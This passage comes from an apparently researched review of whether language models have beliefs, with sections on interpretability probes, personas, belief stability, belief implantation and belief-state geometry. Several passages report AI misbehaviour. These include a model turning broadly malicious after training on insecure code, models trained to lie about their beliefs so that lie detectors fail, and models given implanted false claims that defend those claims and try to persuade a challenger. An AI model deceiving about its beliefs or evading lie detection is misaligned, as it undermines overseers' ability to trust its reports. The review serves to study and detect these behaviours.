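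A single output can't settle what a system believes, because different combinations of belief and desire can explain it. A chatbot that is asked for a newsletter and writes that the earth is "flat" might believe this and want to be honest, or it might believe that the earth is round and want to complete the newsletter. The two hypotheses predict different answers on other tasks, such as estimating the length of a flight from Sydney to Santiago. Goldstein and Lederman propose that chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also have whatever goals the prompt gives them. The request for a newsletter can then explain why the chatbot writes "flat", even if it believes that the earth is round.

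Smolin and Wilder turned the definition into a test. They asked models 16 questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers, and it predicted the other answers well for highly capable models but much less well for weaker ones. This result weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside language models, that the models provide too little behavioural evidence.

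The main objection to interpretationism is that a lookup table can give the right answers without representing anything. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to behavioural tests of world models. An interpretationist can reply that a table fails when it lacks an entry. If a system's behaviour continued to fit a belief in every situation, an interpretationist would say that the system had the belief, however it worked inside. Someone who requires an internal representation would still disagree, and no further test of behaviour could settle the dispute.

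### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to whole claims, such as believing a claim or wanting it to be true. It uses evidence from both behaviour and internal mechanisms. A list of active concepts isn't enough for this, as the sentences about Greg and Laura showed. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points out that even a list of complete claims would leave out whether a system expected a war or was trying to cause one.

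Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would keep a running record of another system's attitudes. Part of the log for a model that is completing the flat-earth newsletter might be:

| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Continue the newsletter in its author's voice |
| Judgement, credence 0.98 | The author believes that the earth is flat |
| Judgement, credence 0.001 | The earth is flat |
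| Action | Write "flat" |

A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every possible q. One solution is to log only active attitudes and leave out standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and standing beliefs would be in the weights. Chalmers also hopes later versions could record a system's reasons for its attitudes and the mechanisms behind them.

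The question goes back to 1974, when the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can read every weight and activation in a network. They lack a full theory of how to get from those numbers to beliefs and desires. Most existing theories rely on what a state correlates with (information) or what it leads the system to do (use). Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use.

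Chalmers finds serious obstacles in the current methods:

- Training a probe requires knowing which claims are true. Methods that trace or edit a stored fact handle only one fact at a time.
- Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody expected, but they are better at finding concepts than whole claims.
- These methods don't clearly distinguish beliefs from goals or from suppositions made for the sake of argument.
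- A model's written reasoning consists of whole sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it can misstate or omit what led to the answer.

Another difficulty is that the content of a belief may depend on the believer's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves exactly like water. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything inside their heads is the same as in ours. So even a complete description of a network might not determine what its beliefs are about. Chalmers suggests that a log of a network's beliefs could often avoid the problem by using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

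Chalmers answers those who think machines can't have beliefs by introducing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Researchers can therefore log a model's generalized attitudes without first settling whether machines have minds. But Shanahan's warning still applies, because such a log wouldn't show that the model believes things the way people do.

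*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the programme needs behavioural evidence as well as internal evidence. Chalmers also gives behaviour a role. If a model's answer to a question changes with the wording of the prompt, he would say that it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

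### Whose belief is it?

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that Australia has just moved its capital to Perth, and another user, in a separate conversation, tells it that the new capital is Melbourne. In each conversation, the chatbot accepts the news and answers accordingly. If it has acquired a new belief in each, those beliefs aren't in the weights, because neither message changed the weights. The older belief that Canberra is the capital came from the weights, which were the same in both conversations.

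Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether it has a genuine mind. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons for rejecting two alternatives, the model and the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. A company may process successive messages of one conversation on hardware in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

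Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, their term for one model running on one conversation. The two views differ when a service switches models partway through. Chalmers would say the same entity continues, while Beckmann and Butlin would say a new mind takes over. When a transformer processes text, its attention heads store vectors for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. A different model can't use these vectors, so it has to process the transcript again. If the service had switched models in the middle of the rhyming line, the plan to end with "rabbit" would have been lost, and the new model might have ended with "habit".

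The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the impression of a continuing speaker in a conversation is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one prediction to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the vectors stored for earlier tokens provide much richer connections. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 of them (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). But they also say that the same model can rebuild these vectors almost exactly from the transcript. The number of connections alone therefore doesn't show that a believer persists, since Birch could answer that the vectors contain little that the transcript and weights don't already determine.

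A single conversation might also contain more than one believer. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant, but a persona with different values can emerge during a long conversation or after further training on a narrow task. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two more candidates for the believer, which are the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active and the machinery in a model that produces a persona wherever that persona appears.

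If the machinery is the believer, one assistant believes both that the capital has moved to Perth and that it has moved to Melbourne. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules out the view. They compare the conversations to branches that start from the same point and have different experiences. They find contradictory beliefs in different branches no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

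The researchers also ran a small experiment on how personas persist. A long conversation had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They moved the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it said "ghost in the machine" every time before the edit and "language model" every time after it. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through the model's stored activations.

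Playing a character doesn't always create a new believer. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses two people, Roberta and Callum, who play characters in a game. An observer could predict much of what Roberta does by attributing beliefs to her character, the Queen. But if she does something wildly out of character and Callum stops the game to object, the observer has to think about the two players. An interpretationist therefore has reason to count two minds rather than four. *Fictionalism about Personas* similarly treats a language model's personas as fictional characters that the model generates. It argues that those who attribute real mental states to personas can't explain how training would produce those states.

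A model's truth representations could help distinguish a role from a change of belief. If the model continued to represent the earth as round while it wrote the newsletter, the flat-earth author would be only a role. If it came to represent the earth as flat and used this in other tasks, there would be a better case that something in the conversation believed the earth was flat. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence of both kinds. Sturgeon and colleagues found in 2026 that models playing historical figures kept their truth representations largely intact, while training that made models broadly malicious changed these representations more. Lampinen and colleagues reported the same year that the direction separating true claims from false ones can depend on the persona. A probe that correctly identifies the helpful assistant's beliefs may therefore be wrong when the same model adopts another persona.

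## Can a language model's beliefs be measured and changed?

A probe must find how a model's activations represent truth before it can read a persona's beliefs, and training one usually requires statements that people have labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the labels by using the constraint that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values.

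### Contrast-consistent search

In their method, contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues wrote out each yes-or-no question in a list twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations at the end of each version. One version is true and the other is false, but they differ much more obviously in their last word. To hide that difference, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No".

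A linear probe then turns the two activation vectors into two numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability near 0.5.

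| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Without the confidence loss, the probe could give 0.5 for everything, and without the consistency loss it could give 0 for everything. The loss is also lower for 0.99 than for 0.6 whatever the model's credence is, so the probe's output can't measure how strongly a model believes something. Because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, the method sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever labelling of the groups was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

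Over ten sets of questions and five models, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on UnifiedQA went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This was early evidence, from a single model, that a model's activations can contain a right answer that the model doesn't write.

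Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. One probe at the last layer had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, although only about half of each group were true.

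Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. It may have failed partly because this probe had a hidden layer. When the two groups have the same average activation, a linear probe is much less able to tell them apart, but a nonlinear one can use other differences. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried several other set-ups, and none did much better than chance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness. Even if the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent difference may not correspond to knowledge.

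Better data preparation might deal with "not", but coherence alone can't single out truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for "true and commonly believed" would satisfy the same rule, because the probability that a claim is both and the probability that it isn't both add up to 1.

### Truth directions

Labels exclude some of these alternatives, but not all. When Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes, the probes were right about only 37 to 41 percent of negated scientific facts. A score that far below half means the probes were responding to something that negation doesn't change, such as how closely "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated. When they added the non-negated scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

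They also point out that even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. The probe is trained to be right, and it can be right by using the model's information in a way that the model doesn't. Similarly, someone could forecast share prices very well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered some of these criticisms with sets of short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They included negated statements because the true ones are often unlikely text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which would make the statement false. A probe that detects probable text should therefore do badly on negated statements.

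Marks and Tegmark first looked for where LLaMA-2-13B represents whether a statement is true. They prompted it to label statements as TRUE or FALSE, ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those for the same statement about Toronto, which is true. This changed the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point just before the model's answer. They concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably represent whether it is true.

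At that position, they used the difference-in-means method to find truth directions. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter model. In both models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which is hard to explain if the probes had learned only about numbers.

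To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations for false translations and subtracted them for true ones. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, they measured the effect of an edit as

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for edited false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels the edited statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The same measure works in reverse for true statements.

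| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
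| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe for two categories. The three methods classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the edits based on difference in means worked much better, so classification accuracy alone is a poor guide to which direction a model uses.

The direction in the bottom row casts doubt on the claim that these edits change the model's representation of truth. It came from text that states no facts and ends in either a very likely word or a less likely one. It classified some statements as true or false less accurately than chance, yet adding it often made the smaller model accept false translations. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because true translations are nearly always more probable as text. A successful edit on one kind of sentence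 is therefore not enough to identify a truth direction. The direction must also correctly classify sentences where truth and probability differ.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" using such uncontroversial statements. Their edits also change only the model's answer when it is asked whether a statement is true. A harder test, as in the umbrella example in the previous section, is whether the model would act differently on an unrelated task.

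*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a language model might learn such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a false claim, a model therefore predicts the next sentence better if it represents the author as unreliable. A one-layer transformer trained on such text memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. The researchers found signs of the same pattern in pretrained language models.

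Detecting a hidden belief is still unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to check the hidden beliefs. When ordinary models lied because a prompt led them to, four lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But on the 13 trained models, activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities were much less accurate. Only a judge that read the written reasoning did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 (averaged over lies and honest answers), and it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

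### Strong beliefs and stable beliefs

Truth probes usually evaluate one statement at a time. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this stability separately from the belief's strength.

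They use a probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, developed in response to flaws they saw in earlier truth probes. It gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, where "neither" covers cases such as claims about invented cities. If "true" gets the highest probability, Dies and colleagues count the statement as a belief, and if "neither" does, as a suspended judgement. The stability of a belief P is then

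γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here x ranges over the other claims in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and probe its activations. Suppose t is 0.6 and there are five other claims. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway drops to 0.4 given "Oslo is in Sweden" but stays above 0.6 given each of the other four, the belief's stability is 4/5, or 0.8.

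Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. In a typical model, the strength of a belief explained 39 to 47 percent of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject. Much of the remaining variation could be noise, but the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. The correlations were positive for 99 percent of the pairs of models, though typically only 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers note that using the same probing method and sentences for every model could account for some of the agreement.

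To see whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of the model's first answer had moved in either direction. On average, it moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03, and in 24 of the combinations the confidence interval included zero. A stable belief can also be false, so a model that held on to a mistake against all evidence would still score highly for stability.

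The same data provide a test of probabilistic coherence. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true, and neither true nor false if x is false. The conditional therefore can't be more likely to be true than P alone, and if x has a 20 percent probability of being false, the conditional must have at least a 20 percent probability of being neither. The test includes two further inequalities, and at most 0.21 percent of the pairs of claims satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject.

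A violation of any size counts as a failure in this test, and slight errors in the probes would be enough to cause one. The researchers therefore also measured how far each set of probabilities was from the nearest coherent set. The typical adjustment needed was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for definitions. By this measure the models are fairly close to coherent, though some beliefs are so near the threshold t that even a small adjustment could change their stability. The stability scores also depend on how Pr(P | x) is estimated. A different method ranked the beliefs similarly but moved most of the scores closer to 1.

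### Beliefs inferred from choices

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief predicts a model's answers, using 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf games. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher average result.

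The 16 questions about each case asked for one numerical probability, two rougher judgements of probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions presented the same problem in three ways, at four different odds. At odds of 2 to 1, for example, the instructions were to act if the probability was above one third, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to take or refuse a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 point otherwise. For a model with credence z, a bet at odds of r to 1 has an expected gain of

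rz − (1 − z)

which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, that is one third, so a consistent decision-maker would give the same answer to all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a simple statistical model with one hidden number, z, for each case. The probability p_j that the language model says yes to decision j depends on z through

ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = α_j + β_j ln(z / (1 − z)), with β_j > 0

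Each decision has its own α_j and β_j, but all share the same z. The formula's simplicity matters because the digits of a single number could otherwise encode any 16 answers. A positive β_j means a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Allowing two hidden numbers, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

On new cases, the researchers inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for small ones. When the fit had used only other domains and other ways of presenting the decision, the predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but lost much of their accuracy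 for weaker ones.

For the best models, the single stated probability was almost as informative as all the other answers together. It had over 90 percent of their predictive performance, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if all the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have more than 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

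The inferred belief is partly specific to a single run of the model. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning per case. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variance in the answers to a single case depended on which passage preceded them. Answers given after one passage helped predict decisions made after another, but answers given after the same passage as the decision usually predicted it better. This suggests that runs with the same weights share part of their beliefs and acquire the rest as they reason.

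Smolin and Wilder cite two papers that reach less favourable conclusions. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal and colleagues, 2025) finds that models' actions don't match their stated confidence.

These findings are compatible with a high concordance. Suppose a model states a probability of 60 percent but refuses a bet at 2 to 1, which has an expected gain of 0.8 points. Its action contradicts its stated probability, but if it takes such bets only when its inferred belief is above 75 percent, its choices can still be predicted from that belief. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed more confidence to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined,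 these differences largely disappeared.

The test also doesn't check for some kinds of incoherence. Each case concerns only one uncertain event, so a model could pass while giving "A and B" a higher probability than A. The results are good evidence that capable models act on something like a degree of belief about a single question, but not that their beliefs about many questions are consistent with one another.

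### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can study how a model's beliefs fit together by changing one and looking for effects on the others. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether editing one belief changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated beliefs alone. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used stricter tests, implanting false claims and checking whether models used them in distantly related tasks, defended them when challenged and represented them internally like ordinary knowledge.

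They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct weight editing.** AlphaEdit treats a weight matrix W as a store that turns a vector k, for a subject, into a vector v, for a fact about it. It looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k gives the new fact, while Δk₀ = 0 for the subjects k₀ whose facts should stay the same.
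- **Fine-tuning on synthetic documents.** A model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers trained the edited model to predict 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't keep bringing up the claim.

AlphaEdit changes short statements, such as the best baking temperature for a cake, from 350 to 450 °F. The synthetic documents can describe a whole world, including why bakers prefer 450 °F and what follows from it. To make the comparison fairer, Slocum and colleagues broke up each description into short statements for AlphaEdit. The 24 claims varied in plausibility:

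| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

**Generalisation.** The researchers gave the models tasks that depended on a claim but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. With prompting or synthetic documents, the models usually worked as if the claim were true, though less often when it was obviously false. One model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.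 AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. The results for recent events overstate the methods' effect, because the unedited model already found many of those claims plausible.

The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the false claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, and AlphaEdit's changes also failed to hold. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference to a version of Qwen 3 32B trained in this way. It sometimes mentioned that people usually bake cakes at 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F.

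The exceptions were mostly obvious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This looks more like the "in-between believing" that Schwitzgebel describes in people than like a stable belief.

Better wording alone would not fix the prompt's weakness. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to treat any claim in a special part of the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but these models still gave way to repeated objections more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

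Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe, which reads a model's activations, on general knowledge and applied it to claims implanted by prompting or by training on documents. With either method, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But the prompted models had often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A truth probe can therefore respond to claims a model accepts only temporarily, as well as to those it will keep believing.

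They then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones together. The test also included 20 other facts. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to separate false statements from true ones, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but among those implanted with documents, it missed all the claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

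The strict probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other claims. The researchers analysed the probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, so the probe may have detected their style rather than any doubt the model had about the claims.

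## Do language models also simulate what actions would do?

A language model may believe that cakes bake best at 350 °F and still be unable to work out what would happen if someone opened the oven halfway through. Working that out requires a predictive environment model, which a language model could lack even if it had many beliefs. Some research on this question starts from the belief state, a concept from control theory that is easy to confuse with a belief.

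### Belief states and beliefs

A belief state gives a probability for every state the environment might be in. Suppose the walker in the five-cell corridor doesn't know where it starts, so each cell has a probability of 0.2. It has a sensor that detects bumps into a wall, but it turns the sensor on only after its first move. If b(s) is the probability of state s before an action a, the probability of state s′ after the action and an observation o is

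b′(s′) = Σ_s P(s′, o | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum covers every way of ending up in s′ while observing o. Dividing by the total probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R, with the sensor off | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R again, with a bump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
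| R again, without a bump | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first R moves each cell's probability one cell to the right, except that cell 4 keeps its own probability and gains cell 3's. On the second R, the walker can bump into the wall only if it is already in cell 4, so a bump reveals the walker's position.

The 0.4 for cell 4 looks like a credence that the walker is in cell 4, and an agent could use it as one when acting. But a belief can be unreasonable, whereas a belief state is by definition the correct distribution given the process and the observations. A belief state also needs to include only what helps predict the observations. For a model reading the flat-earth newsletter, that includes what the author believes but not the shape of the earth, which doesn't affect the next word. A network could therefore represent the belief state for a text very well without having any belief about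 whether the text is true.

### The geometry of belief states

The simplest processes for studying belief states have no actions. A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin toss. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each and applies the update rule to every token:

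| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | R is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, two zeros in a row can follow "0, 1" but never "1, 0". A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this information.

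In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind and looked for the belief states in their activations. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. For one process, called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

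In Mess3, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. A second process gives better evidence that the network represents more than the next token. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that depends on whether they are equal, and has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states much better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations from all layers. They explain that the last layer can discard differences that don't affect the next token.

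These networks had trained on a single process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ordinary open language models sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that the probe uses, the models still predicted well if the replacement fitted the sequence, but much worse if it was an unrelated belief state.

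The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often this happens. On 10 of the 40 processes, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than a predictor that uses only the previous letter. Even Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters. Its activations often contained enough information for better predictions than it made, much like the taxi network's when it got lost.

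A full belief state can be very large. For ten independent corridors of five cells, a joint distribution covers 5¹⁰ combinations and needs 9,765,624 numbers, while a separate distribution for each corridor needs only 40 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a network can store such distributions in perpendicular sets of directions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found that transformers do something similar for two agents that respond to each other. They prove that an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can keep a separate belief state for each one if the agents' states were uncorrelated at the start. When they replaced one agent's belief state in a trained transformer with one from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to what the update rule gives for the altered belief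 state. Edits were less precise for some other processes, and separate tracking can be impossible when the observer sees a less detailed record of the agents' behaviour.

It is harder to say whether models keep belief states when they read ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that a hidden Markov process generated all the text in the original experiments, and that nobody can write down such a process for English. It proposes hiding one variable with known dynamics in natural-looking text. It also distinguishes belief states from the way a model arranges the concepts those beliefs are about. For example, the circle of weekdays shows how a model arranges the seven days, whereas a belief state about what day it is would give each day a probability.

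### Training a model to keep a belief state

Predicting the next token doesn't by itself force a transformer to summarise the past, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them. The box models, which collected the relevant sentences only after the question arrived, worked this way. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a training objective that encourages a running summary instead. While the transformer trains, a small second network learns to predict its next final-layer activation vector, h_{t+1}, from the current one, h_t, and the next token, x_{t+1}. The combined loss is

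L = L_token + λ₁L_latent + λ₂L_KL

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second penalises errors in the predicted vector, and the third penalises differences between the token probabilities produced from the predicted and real vectors. The transformer can't make its vectors easy to predict by making them all identical, because it would then fail at the next-token task. As a further precaution, the researchers treat the real h_{t+1} as a fixed target.

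They prove that if both the token predictions and the vector predictions are perfect, h_t contains everything in the past that matters for the future. One can read the next token's probabilities from h_t, combine h_t with any possible token to get h_{t+1}, and repeat to get the probability of every continuation. They call such a vector a belief state, a broader use of the term, since the vector needn't consist of probabilities.

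The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary. A vector that stored the whole text would also meet its conditions, because it is easy to update by appending the next token. Any compression has to come from the vector's limited size and the second network's simplicity. Teoh and colleagues report that their method did better than ordinary training on tests of world modelling, planning and language modelling. The second network can also draft several tokens ahead for the transformer to check, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

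They describe the next token as the "action" that changes the latent state, so the second network resembles the transition model of a reinforcement-learning agent. But a token in a transcript may record either what an agent did or how the world responded. A network that can predict the transcript can't necessarily predict the response to an arbitrary action.

### Models of the environment, the agent and both

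Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models by what they take as given and what they predict:

| Model | Takes as given | Predicts | Example from the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
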